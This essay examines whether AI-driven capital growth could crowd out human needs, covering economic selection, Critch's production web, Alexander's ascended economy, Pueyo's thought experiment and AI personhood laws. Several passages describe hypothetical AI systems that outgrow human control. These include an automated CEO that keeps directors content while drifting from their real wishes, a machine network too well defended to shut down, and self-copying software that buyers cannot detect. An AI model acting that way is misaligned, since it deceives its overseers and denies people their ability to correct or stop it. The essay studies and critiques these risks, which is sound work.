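# The Risk That Capital Growth Through AI Crowds Out Human Life and Values

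## How the growth of capital could work against people and other living things

Capital is money and equipment that its owners use to make a profit. In many countries, its growth has accompanied large and lasting rises in living standards, and many people hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will continue that pattern. Some writers in economics, philosophy, ecology and AI safety argue that the pattern could end. If machines do most of the work people now do in the economy, capital could keep growing, but its growth could depend little on what people need. It could eventually take up the energy, land and materials that people and other organisms live on.

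The argument needs no hostile machine and no firm that wishes anyone harm. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Firms make profits and reinvest part of them, so they grow.
2. Firms that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, and the practices that made them grow spread with them.
3. AI lets firms grow with fewer workers, then with fewer managers, and eventually without the savings that working households now invest.
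4. Energy, land and other scarce inputs go to the buyers who can pay most, and the fastest-growing firms can pay most. People who earn little, and animals and plants, which have never paid for anything, get what remains.

The ideas that firms reinvest and that fast-growing firms spread are old ones about markets in general, but the claim that AI will remove the need for people is a forecast. If that happens, law as well as price will determine whether scarce inputs go to the highest bidder, since a government can reserve land or water for people no matter how much others offer for it.

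### Capital accumulation

In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx distinguished two ways money moves. A peasant sells corn and uses the money to buy clothes, which Marx wrote as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110, which Marx wrote as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. The peasant's wants limit how often the first exchange is worth repeating. The merchant ends with more money than he started with, but £110 is still a limited sum, so he has the same reason to increase it as he had before. Marx concluded that "the circulation of capital has therefore no limits". He explained profit by the exploitation of workers, a theory that most economists reject, but the formula does not depend on it.

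The cotton example can be extended to show how quickly a merchant who reinvests everything outgrows one who spends some of the profit on living. Suppose the merchant starts with £100, makes 10% on every round and puts all of it back into cotton. After ten rounds the merchant has about £259. A second merchant starts with the same £100 and makes the same 10%, but spends half of each profit on food, clothes and a house, and has about £163 after ten rounds. After fifty rounds, the first has roughly £11,700 and the second £1,150, so the first holds 91% of their combined capital.

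In practice, returns do not stay at 10%, because rivals enter the trade and people want only so much cotton. Marx's "no limits" is best read as a point about motive, since nothing in the exchange itself gives the merchant a reason to stop.

### Economic selection

The two merchants also illustrate economic selection, the process by which firms that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, whatever anyone intends. The American economist Armen Alchian gave the classic statement of this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profits came from foresight or luck. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might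 well think they had known where the petrol was. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed course.

In this way, a system can behave as if it had a goal that nobody in it holds. If firms that cut staff grow faster than firms that keep them, after some decades the economy will look as if it aimed to do without staff, even if every manager regretted every dismissal. Alchian's criterion is fairly mild, however. A firm needs to make a profit and do better than its actual rivals, but it does not need to make the largest profit possible. Where competition is weak, a firm can put its workers or neighbours first and still survive.

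Economists often write selection as a "replicator" equation, borrowed from biology:

Δs = f(π − Π) × s

Here, s is a firm's market share, Δs is the change in that share, π is the firm's productivity, and Π is the average productivity of its industry. The function f rises with π − Π, so firms that are more productive than average gain share and the rest lose it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the neat equation suggests. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) followed about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. In all four countries, more productive firms did not grow much faster than less productive ones. Industries became more productive mainly because individual firms improved, and much less because better firms gained market share. This is evidence against the idea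 that competition quickly eliminates every firm that keeps employing people. It is weaker evidence against the idea that such firms will become rare, because firms also copy one another, so a practice can spread through an industry even if few firms go bankrupt.

### The paperclip maximiser and the market

An economy that grew at the expense of everything else would resemble the superintelligence in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, since it could foresee that a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

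A market has no such mind. Bostrom himself denied that corporations are superintelligences, because they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects, and a market is much less integrated than a corporation. Some writers, including the British philosopher Nick Land, do treat capital as a kind of intelligence, but the argument from selection does not depend on that. The paperclip maximiser defends its goal, whereas a legislature can change an economy's direction by taxing one activity and subsidising another, so that different firms become profitable, much as Alchian's traffic changed direction. Firms that profit from the existing rules will lobby to keep them, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms to use the wealth they gain from replacing people to influence governments and public opinion. A market is also harder to correct than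 a single machine in one respect, because it has no central mind to persuade or switch off, and a firm that gives up growth for the public good may simply lose customers to one that does not.

Paperclips are useless to almost everyone in the quantities imagined, whereas firms have so far made profits largely by selling things people want.

### Why markets have mostly served people

In most trade, people both do the work and buy what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending in the United States at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), and labor's share of GDP at around 60%. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and the drinker can pay for it mainly because the drinker also does paid work. Institutions that depend on people's work and cooperation have reason to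 serve them, a tendency known as implicit alignment. This alignment was never complete, since human trafficking is also a market, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Laws, strikes and boycotts have also helped restrain firms.

AI could weaken capital's dependence on people one role at a time. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a capable AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Once such systems choose suppliers and investments better and faster than managers do, a firm that has a manager review each decision may fall behind. People who lose their wages also matter less as customers because they have less to spend, unless dividends or public payments make up the difference.

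People are also a source of investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace workers. Automation that runs too fast can therefore undercut its own funding. Automation stops needing workers' savings at "automation breakaway", the point at which savings out of the income from machines and "artificial labour" cover all the investment that further automation requires. Artificial labour means AI and robots that do the work of people but that a firm can buy and multiply like equipment. Automation can reduce its dependence on workers' savings even where it slightly lowers total output, provided that it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of machines. Those owners may still be people, and the model does not predict when breakaway would happen.

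In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because machines could not exist without them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test this idea in a mathematical model of competing families of AI systems. Some systems spend part of their resources on helping people, and others spend everything on copying themselves. If the help makes humanity better off and people then support all AI systems alike, the families that only copy themselves benefit without spending anything on help, and they outgrow the helpful ones. Helpfulness spreads only when people direct their support to the systems that helped them, for instance by repairing those systems first after a failure that hits every copy at once. This advantage disappears if people judge badly which systems helped, or if AI systems become able to repair themselves.

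The result depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary firms. A company that keeps its staff pays wages that they spend at many businesses, including its competitors. The company bears the whole cost of supporting this demand but gets only a small part of the benefit.

### Relative and absolute loss

People can lose from such a change either relatively, if their share of wealth or income falls, or absolutely, if their standard of living falls. Suppose people receive 90 units of income in an economy of 100, and later 200 in an economy of 2,000. Their income has more than doubled, but their share has dropped from 90% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues count this relative loss as a form of disempowerment, because whoever controls the other 1,800 units largely decides what the economy builds.

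The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows how the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, could fall practically to zero without average wages falling. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all economically valuable work, and computing power that grows without bound. A worker's labour is then worth as much as the computing power needed to replace it. This keeps wages positive, and on average above their level before AGI. But the number of people stays fixed while computing power multiplies, so people contribute a shrinking part of the total. Restrepo puts a human brain at up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁸ for eight billion brains, and cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ for all computers together.

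The model's production uses people and computing power but no fixed stock of land, and this omission matters a great deal. If the price of land in the example above rises in line with total income, it goes up twentyfold, and people whose income has doubled can afford about a ninth of the land they could before. People whose share of total income falls can therefore end up able to afford less of anything whose supply cannot grow, even if their own income rises. Kulveit and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities in a rich economy.

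Recent American figures show that the labour share can fall while hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rises. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labour share of 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, on its own measure the lowest since the series began in 1947, while inflation-adjusted hourly pay had risen by 1.3% over the year. The bureau reported that by the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen again, to 52.8%, and inflation-adjusted hourly pay was 0.1% lower than a year earlier. Neither measure isolates the effect of AI, and a 0.1% change in pay is too small to mean much.

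### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of capital and AI often run together three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

One risk is that the owners of capital will gain at everyone else's expense. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains how this could happen. If machine substitutes are cheap, regulation is light and property rights are strong, wages fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, and all income goes to the owners of capital. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the summary quotes, instead expects machines to go on complementing people. He thinks people who are good at working with the machines will grow very rich and pay others reasonably well for personal services. To settle the question, one would need to know whether wages fall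 after inflation where AI takes over the work, and who owns the firms that profit. A fall in labour's share of income would not be enough evidence, since households might own those firms through their pension funds.

Another claim is that the economy will stop serving any human being, including rich owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a "dual" economy in which AI systems accumulate capital for themselves, alongside people whose property they respect. Growth speeds up, but all the extra growth goes to the AI systems, and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people might be modest. Profits that no person can withdraw or redirect would be evidence for this claim, as would long chains of trade in which nothing finally reaches a human buyer. A shareholder who grows rich and spends the dividends supports the claim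 about owners but counts against this one, because the economy is still serving a person.

The remaining claim is that machine industry will damage the physical conditions organic life needs. The damage depends little on who owns the machines, since a factory owned equally by all citizens draws as much water from a river as one owned by a billionaire. Statistics on wages and profits are therefore of little help, and testing the claim requires measuring the land, water, energy and heat involved, finding out whether cleaner or more efficient machines offset the growth in their number, and knowing how much change the affected organisms can survive.

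## Automated companies that trade only with one another

A company can lose touch with human purposes through a series of decisions that each make business sense. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued this in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He used the term "ascended economy" for one that drifts further from human control until it has no relation to people at all. He took the idea loosely from Nick Land and warned that it was speculation.

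His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company pursues profit, but everyone who deals with it wants something else. Its inventor hopes that technology will improve human life. The workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice.

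Now the company replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones. It replaces the workers with robots, and then the chief executive with software that runs businesses better than any person could. Each change saves money on salaries, which lets the company cut its prices or expand. But those salaries were also how the company served the people who worked there, so after all three changes it serves only its customers and shareholders.

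Software can replace human investors too. Alexander imagined a fund with no human managers, which would take people's money and return more a few years later. Part of his inspiration was the DAO, a leaderless fund that allocated money according to its members' votes. (DAO stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation", now a general name for organisations that run on software rules.) An automated fund can beat its rivals without investing any better, because it pays no managers. If two funds both earn 8% a year and one gives 2% to its managers, the other has about 75% more money after thirty years.

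In the final version, an automated fund owns the battery company, which sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Mines, factories and banks keep growing. Alexander called the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

He then objected to his own argument. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but each still indirectly served a human want. People also put up the first money, so they should remain the "stockholders of last resort" however many funds stand between them and a mine. On this argument, human purposes could disappear only by accident.

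One such accident would be a closed loop of companies. Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, each accepting the other's product as payment. The loop can grow without outside customers if a robot produces more steel than it takes to build. If a robot produces ten tonnes before it wears out and takes eight tonnes to build, ten robots yield enough steel for twelve and a half. If a robot takes twelve tonnes to build, the loop shrinks unless somebody pays to keep it going. A real loop would also need energy, computer chips and spare parts, and Alexander did not claim to know whether a whole economy could run this way without outside customers.

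The other accident would be gradual drift away from what people want. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer does 99% of what the next layer toward the customer wants. If the errors multiply, the mine does about 37% of what the customer wants.

Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive and change everything before anyone could build an economy around it.

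### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a similar outcome could happen without an accident. He told several versions of a story in which humanity dies out, although no single person, company or machine causes it.

The first version begins with software that helps managers. It reads a company's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and soon directs the staff itself. Companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another, especially in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers join them, using robots that can build almost anything given materials, electricity and a place to work. Critch called this network a "production web" because it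 can run without input from outside companies. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the network's human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

For a while, people do very well because the web of automated companies sells them many goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the payment records they would normally audit. Lawyers cannot easily show harm, because harm under competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting nearly everything cheaply. Company directors begin to wonder whether the machines are serving humanity or just placating it.

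By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the web for basic needs, and its facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The web no longer needs human goodwill, so less and less of its output goes to people. In the last stage, it uses up or destroys things that people need but machines don't. Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and oxygen. A company whose workers are robots loses nothing when a river becomes undrinkable, so it has no business reason to protect the river unless someone can pay it or force it to. Critch did not estimate how much industry this destruction would take, and the three are probably not equally vulnerable.

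He then varied the details of the story. In one variant, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up with the web, while governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, and the stricter countries give in. The fastest variant starts with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) that broker deals for a cut of the profits. They win people over with free houses, and within about two years they are covering the earth with factories that build more factories.

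The endings are the same because the same competitive pressure operates in all of them. Critch calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process with many agents that tends to run its course no matter which of them carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, fixing or closing one company may achieve little if another takes over its role, so Critch wanted researchers to work on reducing the competitive pressure itself. Such processes can also be useful, and he supported a proposal for companies to compete at supplying good AI regulation.

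### The shareholder objection

In the comments under Critch's post, an AI alignment researcher asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would behave like this. The researcher argued that such a company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its profits, but in order to have more to give its owners later, and that the pressure to produce does not determine what the owners do with the proceeds. If drinking water ran short, the company could spend its wealth on securing water, as it had on factories. The researcher asked Critch to identify the decision where the company turns against the people it works for.

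Critch replied with a story about a boardroom. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the directors, who correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they insist. Every other board does the same while wishing the rest would stop, and nobody manages to negotiate a halt. Critch regarded alignment as a matter of degree, and tiny shortfalls can build up: a system that keeps 99.99% of what its owners value at each step has kept practically nothing after a million steps.

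The researcher considered this a standard example of misalignment rather than a case of aligned machines going wrong, because the chief executive keeps its directors content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. If engineers can prevent that, the scenario does not happen. The researcher also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. A merchant who spends half of every profit soon falls behind, but an investor who reinvests 95% of returns when the average is 99% would still have at least half of their original share after the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. Another commenter added that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments in time.

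Critch was less confident that they would act. He saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more societies would each keep loosening control over their technology until humanity died out against its will.

His boardroom story explains the early stages better than the last stage. Directors may well give up meetings to keep pace with their rivals, but it is much harder to see why they would keep deferring to the software while their own drinking water ran out. Either the companies have stopped obeying them by then, which is the alignment failure the researcher described, or each board expects rivals to take whatever water it spares. Governments have sometimes solved the second problem for fisheries and rivers with quotas and permits, but that would be much harder if the companies could move to a country that had none.

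### The missing customer

Another objection to both stories is that companies save money by replacing workers but would have no reason to do the work if their customers were replaced too. Graeme, a reader who commented on Alexander's essay, could imagine software replacing managers and investors but doubted that anything could replace consumers. Even if nearly everyone lost their economic role, he wrote, a few million exceptionally rich people who owned the first AI systems would still want things. Other critics argue that a part of the economy that serves only itself is a bubble and will burst.

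This objection is strong as long as people own the companies. A bubble bursts when owners try to exchange their holdings for things they want and find that they are worth less than they thought. But an automated fund that reinvests everything never makes this exchange. In national accounts, a closed economy's output goes to private or public consumption or to investment, and the accounts would still balance if nearly all of it went to investment. The final customer could then be a company buying machines to make more machines. This would require control over wealth to pass from people to something that never spends it on consumption, for example through companies that keep and reinvest their own earnings.

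Human consumption could disappear even while people still own everything. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy with machines, a fixed supply of electricity and one kind of consumer good. The software in each machine determines how much of the machine's output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people, and every new machine carries a copy of that software. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine.

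As a simplified example of the model, suppose that H machines share all the electricity, together produce 4H/(H + 1) units of output in each round, and wear out at the end of it. A single machine produces 2 units. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other, which is the most they can get.

Then a copying error creates software that has each machine build 1.1 new machines before it makes anything for people. If buyers cannot tell these machines from ordinary ones, both kinds get the same share of electricity. While the new machines are still rare, each one has about 117 descendants after fifty rounds, whereas an ordinary machine has one. As their numbers grow, each machine gets less electricity and produces less. Once there are three machines, they produce 3 units in total, all of which go into replacing the machines, leaving nothing for people.

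If buyers could read the software perfectly, the market could prevent this. Machines that copied themselves too much would sell for nothing, and they would die out because firms would cut their power. Ely and Szentes suppose instead that buyers see only an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has made. A very slight bias towards self-copying is hard to detect, and as the bias gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in copying. Some small bias can therefore spread however accurate the signal is, and in the only stable outcome people consume nothing.

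This result describes where such an economy ends up, which could take a very long time to reach. If the bias gives a machine 0.1% more copies per round, its descendants need almost 700 rounds to double. The model also has no government, and its firms cannot rewrite the software. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, discussing an earlier draft in 2023, suggested that rising costs might stop the machines from multiplying and that people might have more kinds of contract with them than the model allows. Rising costs may not be enough, since the model's fixed electricity supply already makes each extra machine less productive. Being able to inspect and correct the software between rounds would probably make more difference.

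### A rich economy with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom worried that such an economy might contain no one who could benefit from it. According to *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading group's summary of his book, artificial minds may in the long run have no conscious experience if it does not help them support themselves. Bostrom compared such a society, full of technical marvels, to "a Disneyland with no children". In a passage reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander expected intense competition to eliminate love, family, art and hobbies because they are not the most productive uses of time, and he read Bostrom as fearing the same for consciousness.

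The worry assumes that a mind can do the same work at least as well without experiencing anything. If consciousness comes automatically with certain kinds of intelligent processing, competition cannot remove it without removing the intelligence too. Researchers do not know which is true. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

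If machines can have experiences, an economy without people could still benefit someone, and its value would depend on how well the machines' lives went. Bostrom discussed this for brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains, in a passage that appears online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* He warned readers against asking whether they would be happy working all the time without ever seeing the people they love. Employers might copy the emulations that most enjoyed working, and software does not get injured. But happiness might not make anyone work harder, and then competition would not favour it. On most ethical views, an economy of suffering workers would be worse than one in which nobody had experiences. An economy of happy workers might be very good for them, but it would not return any farmland or water to the people who had lost it.

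### Purchasing agents and ownerless firms in 2026

Parts of these stories already exist. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what economists know about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. By late 2026 people can subscribe to agents that shop for them.

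When an AI agent shops for someone, there is still a human customer, but the agent may choose things the customer would not have chosen. These mistakes cancel out across the market if they are random and each buyer is small, but Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could stop reflecting what people want if many agents share a bias, such as favouring one online marketplace. They also expect AI to weaken some of the limits on firm size. Large organisations are hard to run because people pass on information slowly and often dislike work, whereas software agents can exchange information almost instantly. A few huge firms might then replace many specialised ones, and much of the trade in Critch's web would take place inside them.

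AI agents still lack a legal identity, with no equivalent of birth certificates for people or registration numbers for companies. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. A government could require every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for what it does. But the law seldom holds people responsible for actions they could not foresee, and an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" could lead to many such actions. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons that can sue and be sued in their own names. They would then need assets of their own for courts to seize, so this approach would allow AI systems to own property.

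Several American states have ruled that out. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or do something related. Four have become law, in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's, which became law on 28 April 2026 according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and all types of machine from the state code's definition of "person". One reason the sponsors gave, in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), was that companies had already named AI-powered robots as chief executives.

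Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Ohio's bill goes further than most. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) explains that it would forbid AI systems to own property or hold a leadership position in a business. That would formally block Alexander's automated chief executive, but a human one could still approve whatever the software recommended.

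Supporters of these laws mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software for harm. Critics think it is too early to settle the question. Some scholars argue that limited personhood, like a company's, would give AI agents a reason to behave safely, while others fear that it would let the agents accumulate wealth and power. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science.

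The bans do little to stop a production web, because a company is already a legal person and can own property whether people or programs make its decisions. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, for example, would exclude AI systems from the definition of a person but keep every entity that state law already recognises as one.

It is less clear whether a company can exist with no human owners. American business corporations generally need human directors, but the rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up an LLC, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. No state legislature designed its law for this purpose, and under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member.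 Foundations, which have no owners, can already own companies, but people sit on their boards.

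## Pueyo's thought experiment: superintelligence that serves the market perfectly

Companies without human owners are rare today, but the ecologist Salvador Pueyo expects competition to favour them if AI becomes capable enough. He presented the argument as a thought experiment in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, which the *Journal of Cleaner Production* accepted in December 2016 and published in 2018. Most writing on superintelligence is about whether engineers can give such a system the goals they intend. Pueyo supposed that they can, and asked what would happen if the system emerged in a neoliberal economy.

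Pueyo took his definition of "neoliberal" from the historian of economics Philip Mirowski. Under neoliberal policies, governments' main job is to create and support capitalist markets without interfering in how they work. One argument for such policies, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that markets can process more information than any human planner. Pueyo thought these policies handed decisions from people to markets, and he saw companies' automated decision systems as part of the same transfer.

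Pueyo made the scenario extreme on purpose. In it, politics places almost no limits on business, and technology is close to the best that physics allows. Companies that use growth-seeking software outgrow the others, so no programmer has to choose growth as the goal of an AI system.

In Pueyo's scenario, "alignment" has an unusual meaning. The software does exactly what the company needs to compete, and money paid to shareholders is a cost. The researcher who challenged Critch, by contrast, assumed that an aligned company would work for its shareholders.

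### The retained-earnings equation

Pueyo, following Galbraith and other economists, held that companies pay for their growth largely out of retained earnings, the part of their earnings that they keep and can reinvest. He wrote the total for all the firms in an economy as:

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is the economy's output. It depends on natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K), which includes intelligent machines. The subscript E stands for environmental conditions, which also affect output. From this output, firms pay wages (w) to workers, returns (i) such as dividends and interest to households, and net taxes (g) to governments. They also have to cover depreciation (δ), the loss of value as capital wears out. Dividends that one firm pays to another cancel out in the total.

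Some invented numbers show what is at stake for households:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Dividends and interest to households | 15 | 0 |
| Depreciation | 15 | 15 |
| Net taxes | 5 | 5 |
| Retained earnings | 5 | 60 |

Retained earnings rise twelvefold, although the economy produces no more than before. If households spend everything they receive, their purchases fall from 75 to 20. Firms make up the difference by increasing their machinery purchases from 20 units to 75, of which 15 replace worn-out machines and 60 are additions.

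### How competition changes each term

Pueyo did not assume that machines would replace every worker. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need scarce metals. A person might therefore remain cheaper than a machine for tasks that need neither great strength nor great intelligence. He expected AI to take the jobs of senior managers, among others.

Pueyo thought wages could fall even for people who kept their jobs. Companies influence what people want, and he cited evidence that advertising makes people work longer hours for lower pay. With much better AI, companies could make people addicted to both consumption and work, and wages would drop to the minimum people need to survive and keep working. If machines became cheaper than people at everything, wages would fall to zero. The addiction is the most speculative step in the paper, since a company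 that pays its workers almost nothing has little reason to spend money making them want things.

Pueyo expected dividends to disappear for a different reason. Firms that pay profits to households have less to reinvest than nonprofits or firms owned by other firms, so they would lose out to them. Owners currently provide a service by deciding where to invest, but he noted that automated systems already carried out between half and two-thirds of US share trading. These systems normally trade on behalf of somebody who keeps the gains, so the figure is limited evidence that dividends would disappear.

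With low wages and no dividends, most of the remaining demand would come from firms buying equipment from one another. Pueyo concluded that this activity would serve no purpose, and he admitted that it might not even maximize growth for the economy as a whole. A forum essay, *Evolution & Freedom*, is more hopeful about markets, arguing that they supply whatever their participants demand, so a future shaped by intelligent beings need not end in the pursuit of money for its own sake. This is a good reply as long as the beings who want something other than growth still have money to spend.

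Taxes would still exist in this scenario. Governments would still serve markets, and would negotiate with firms over how much money they needed to do so. They would also keep their powers of surveillance and coercion, although software would make more and more of their decisions.

The equation has no term for environmental damage, so a firm that pollutes a river loses retained earnings only if the pollution lowers output or leads to a tax. Pueyo expected superintelligent firms to use resources very efficiently and to make equipment last longer where competition did not force them to replace it quickly. Energy would become the main limit, because a firm with enough of it can recover even minerals scattered through the environment. But firms seeking to grow would use the savings to expand, an extreme form of the rebound effect, and even if they ran on nuclear fusion, their waste heat would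 eventually warm the planet. GDP could keep rising without more energy or materials, for instance through online services, but people might gain nothing from that.

### Why Pueyo thinks the rich are not safe

Bostrom argued that if GDP became astronomically large, even a tiny share of it would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that such a share might buy very little if food prices rose with the economy, as land prices did in the earlier example. He argued that the rich would lose their incomes too, since AI would take over the work of senior managers and competition would eliminate firms that paid dividends.

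Pueyo compared people who drew profits from superintelligent firms to parasites, which live off organisms that process information better than they do. Parasites die in large numbers, and their species survive by breeding fast. Shareholders cannot do that, so he expected their position to be unstable.

The comparison with a tapeworm leaves out shareholders' legal rights to vote out the directors, go to court or sell the company. Pueyo's prediction could come true only if courts stopped enforcing those rights or companies without human shareholders outgrew the rest.

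Much of his politics depends on this point. He wrote that wealthy people can protect themselves from most environmental and social problems but not from this one, so they have a selfish reason to support the change he wanted, which was degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller and more equal economy. The owners of AI companies have no such reason if they can in fact expect to do very well. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also treats alignment as partly an economic question.

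### One firm that pays its owners and one that does not

Suppose the two cotton merchants are firms that start with £100 million each, and that the second pays half of its 10% profit to its owners. After 50 years they have again grown about 117-fold and 11-fold, so the first holds 91% of their combined capital.

By then the other firm's owners have received about £1,050 million in dividends. They may have spent it on houses and holidays, which is what many people want capital for. If they had instead bought shares in other firms that earned 10% and reinvested their earnings, their total wealth would have kept pace with the first firm. In this example, competition rewards reinvestment by either the firm or its owners.

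A firm that pays dividends can also keep up by running its business better. If it earned 20% and paid out half, it would grow as fast as a rival that earned 10% and paid out nothing. The rival may also run out of good projects as it grows. If its return fell to 5%, it would grow no faster than a firm that earned 10% and paid out half.

### Do firms maximise growth or profit?

Pueyo relied on economists, including John Kenneth Galbraith and Marc Lavoie, who hold that firms in capitalist markets tend to maximise growth. Most economists assume instead that firms maximise profit. The two aims often lead to the same decisions, but they lead to different ones when a firm has used up its best opportunities. A firm run for profit then pays its spare money out to its owners, while one run for growth still spends it on expansion.

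Milton Friedman defended the usual assumption in 1953 with a stricter version of Alchian's argument, in which the firms that earn the most from their money prosper. Economists have since tested this argument mathematically, and the results depend heavily on how firms raise money.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) first models an economy without a capital market, where a firm can grow only if its owner reinvests. Under reasonable conditions, firms that maximise profit drive out those that do not, though a somewhat less profitable firm can win if its owner is more patient. This is close to Pueyo's reasoning, except that the winning owners are people who go on consuming. Even then, prices can rise and fall in endless cycles that leave the economy producing less than it could.

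Blume and Easley then added a capital market. If all investors judge firms correctly, they never fund the ones that fail to maximise profit, so there are none for selection to eliminate. If investors disagree, some who misjudge firms can grow richer and keep such firms in business indefinitely.

Dutta and Radner (1999) reached a conclusion more favourable to Pueyo in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. In their model, earnings vary at random and each extra pound of capital adds less than the one before. A firm that maximises the value of its payouts builds up a reserve of a certain size and pays out everything above it, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that keeps adding to its reserve has some chance of surviving forever, so after a very long time nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profit.

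"Eventually" could mean decades or millennia, depending on the size of the firm's reserve. Suppose each year has a 50% chance of being bad and one good year refills the reserve. A firm whose reserve would run out after five bad years in a row lasts 62 years on average, while one whose reserve would run out after ten lasts more than 2,000.

The model also doesn't imply that firms will pay investors nothing. A firm can survive forever while paying a steady dividend, as long as the dividend is smaller than its average earnings. Every firm must also offer investors the market rate of return before it can open.

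Large firms may also sacrifice profit to gain on their rivals. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can do this by hurting its rivals more than itself, for example in a price war. Such a firm might become dominant without maximising profit, although it would not necessarily be maximising growth either.

### How strongly selection acts on real firms

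Any of these pressures could be too weak to matter within a human lifetime. In the manufacturing firms that Dosi and colleagues studied, productivity accounted for only about a sixth to a fifth of the variation in sales growth. Almost all of that came from recent changes in a firm's productivity rather than from how productive it was to begin with.

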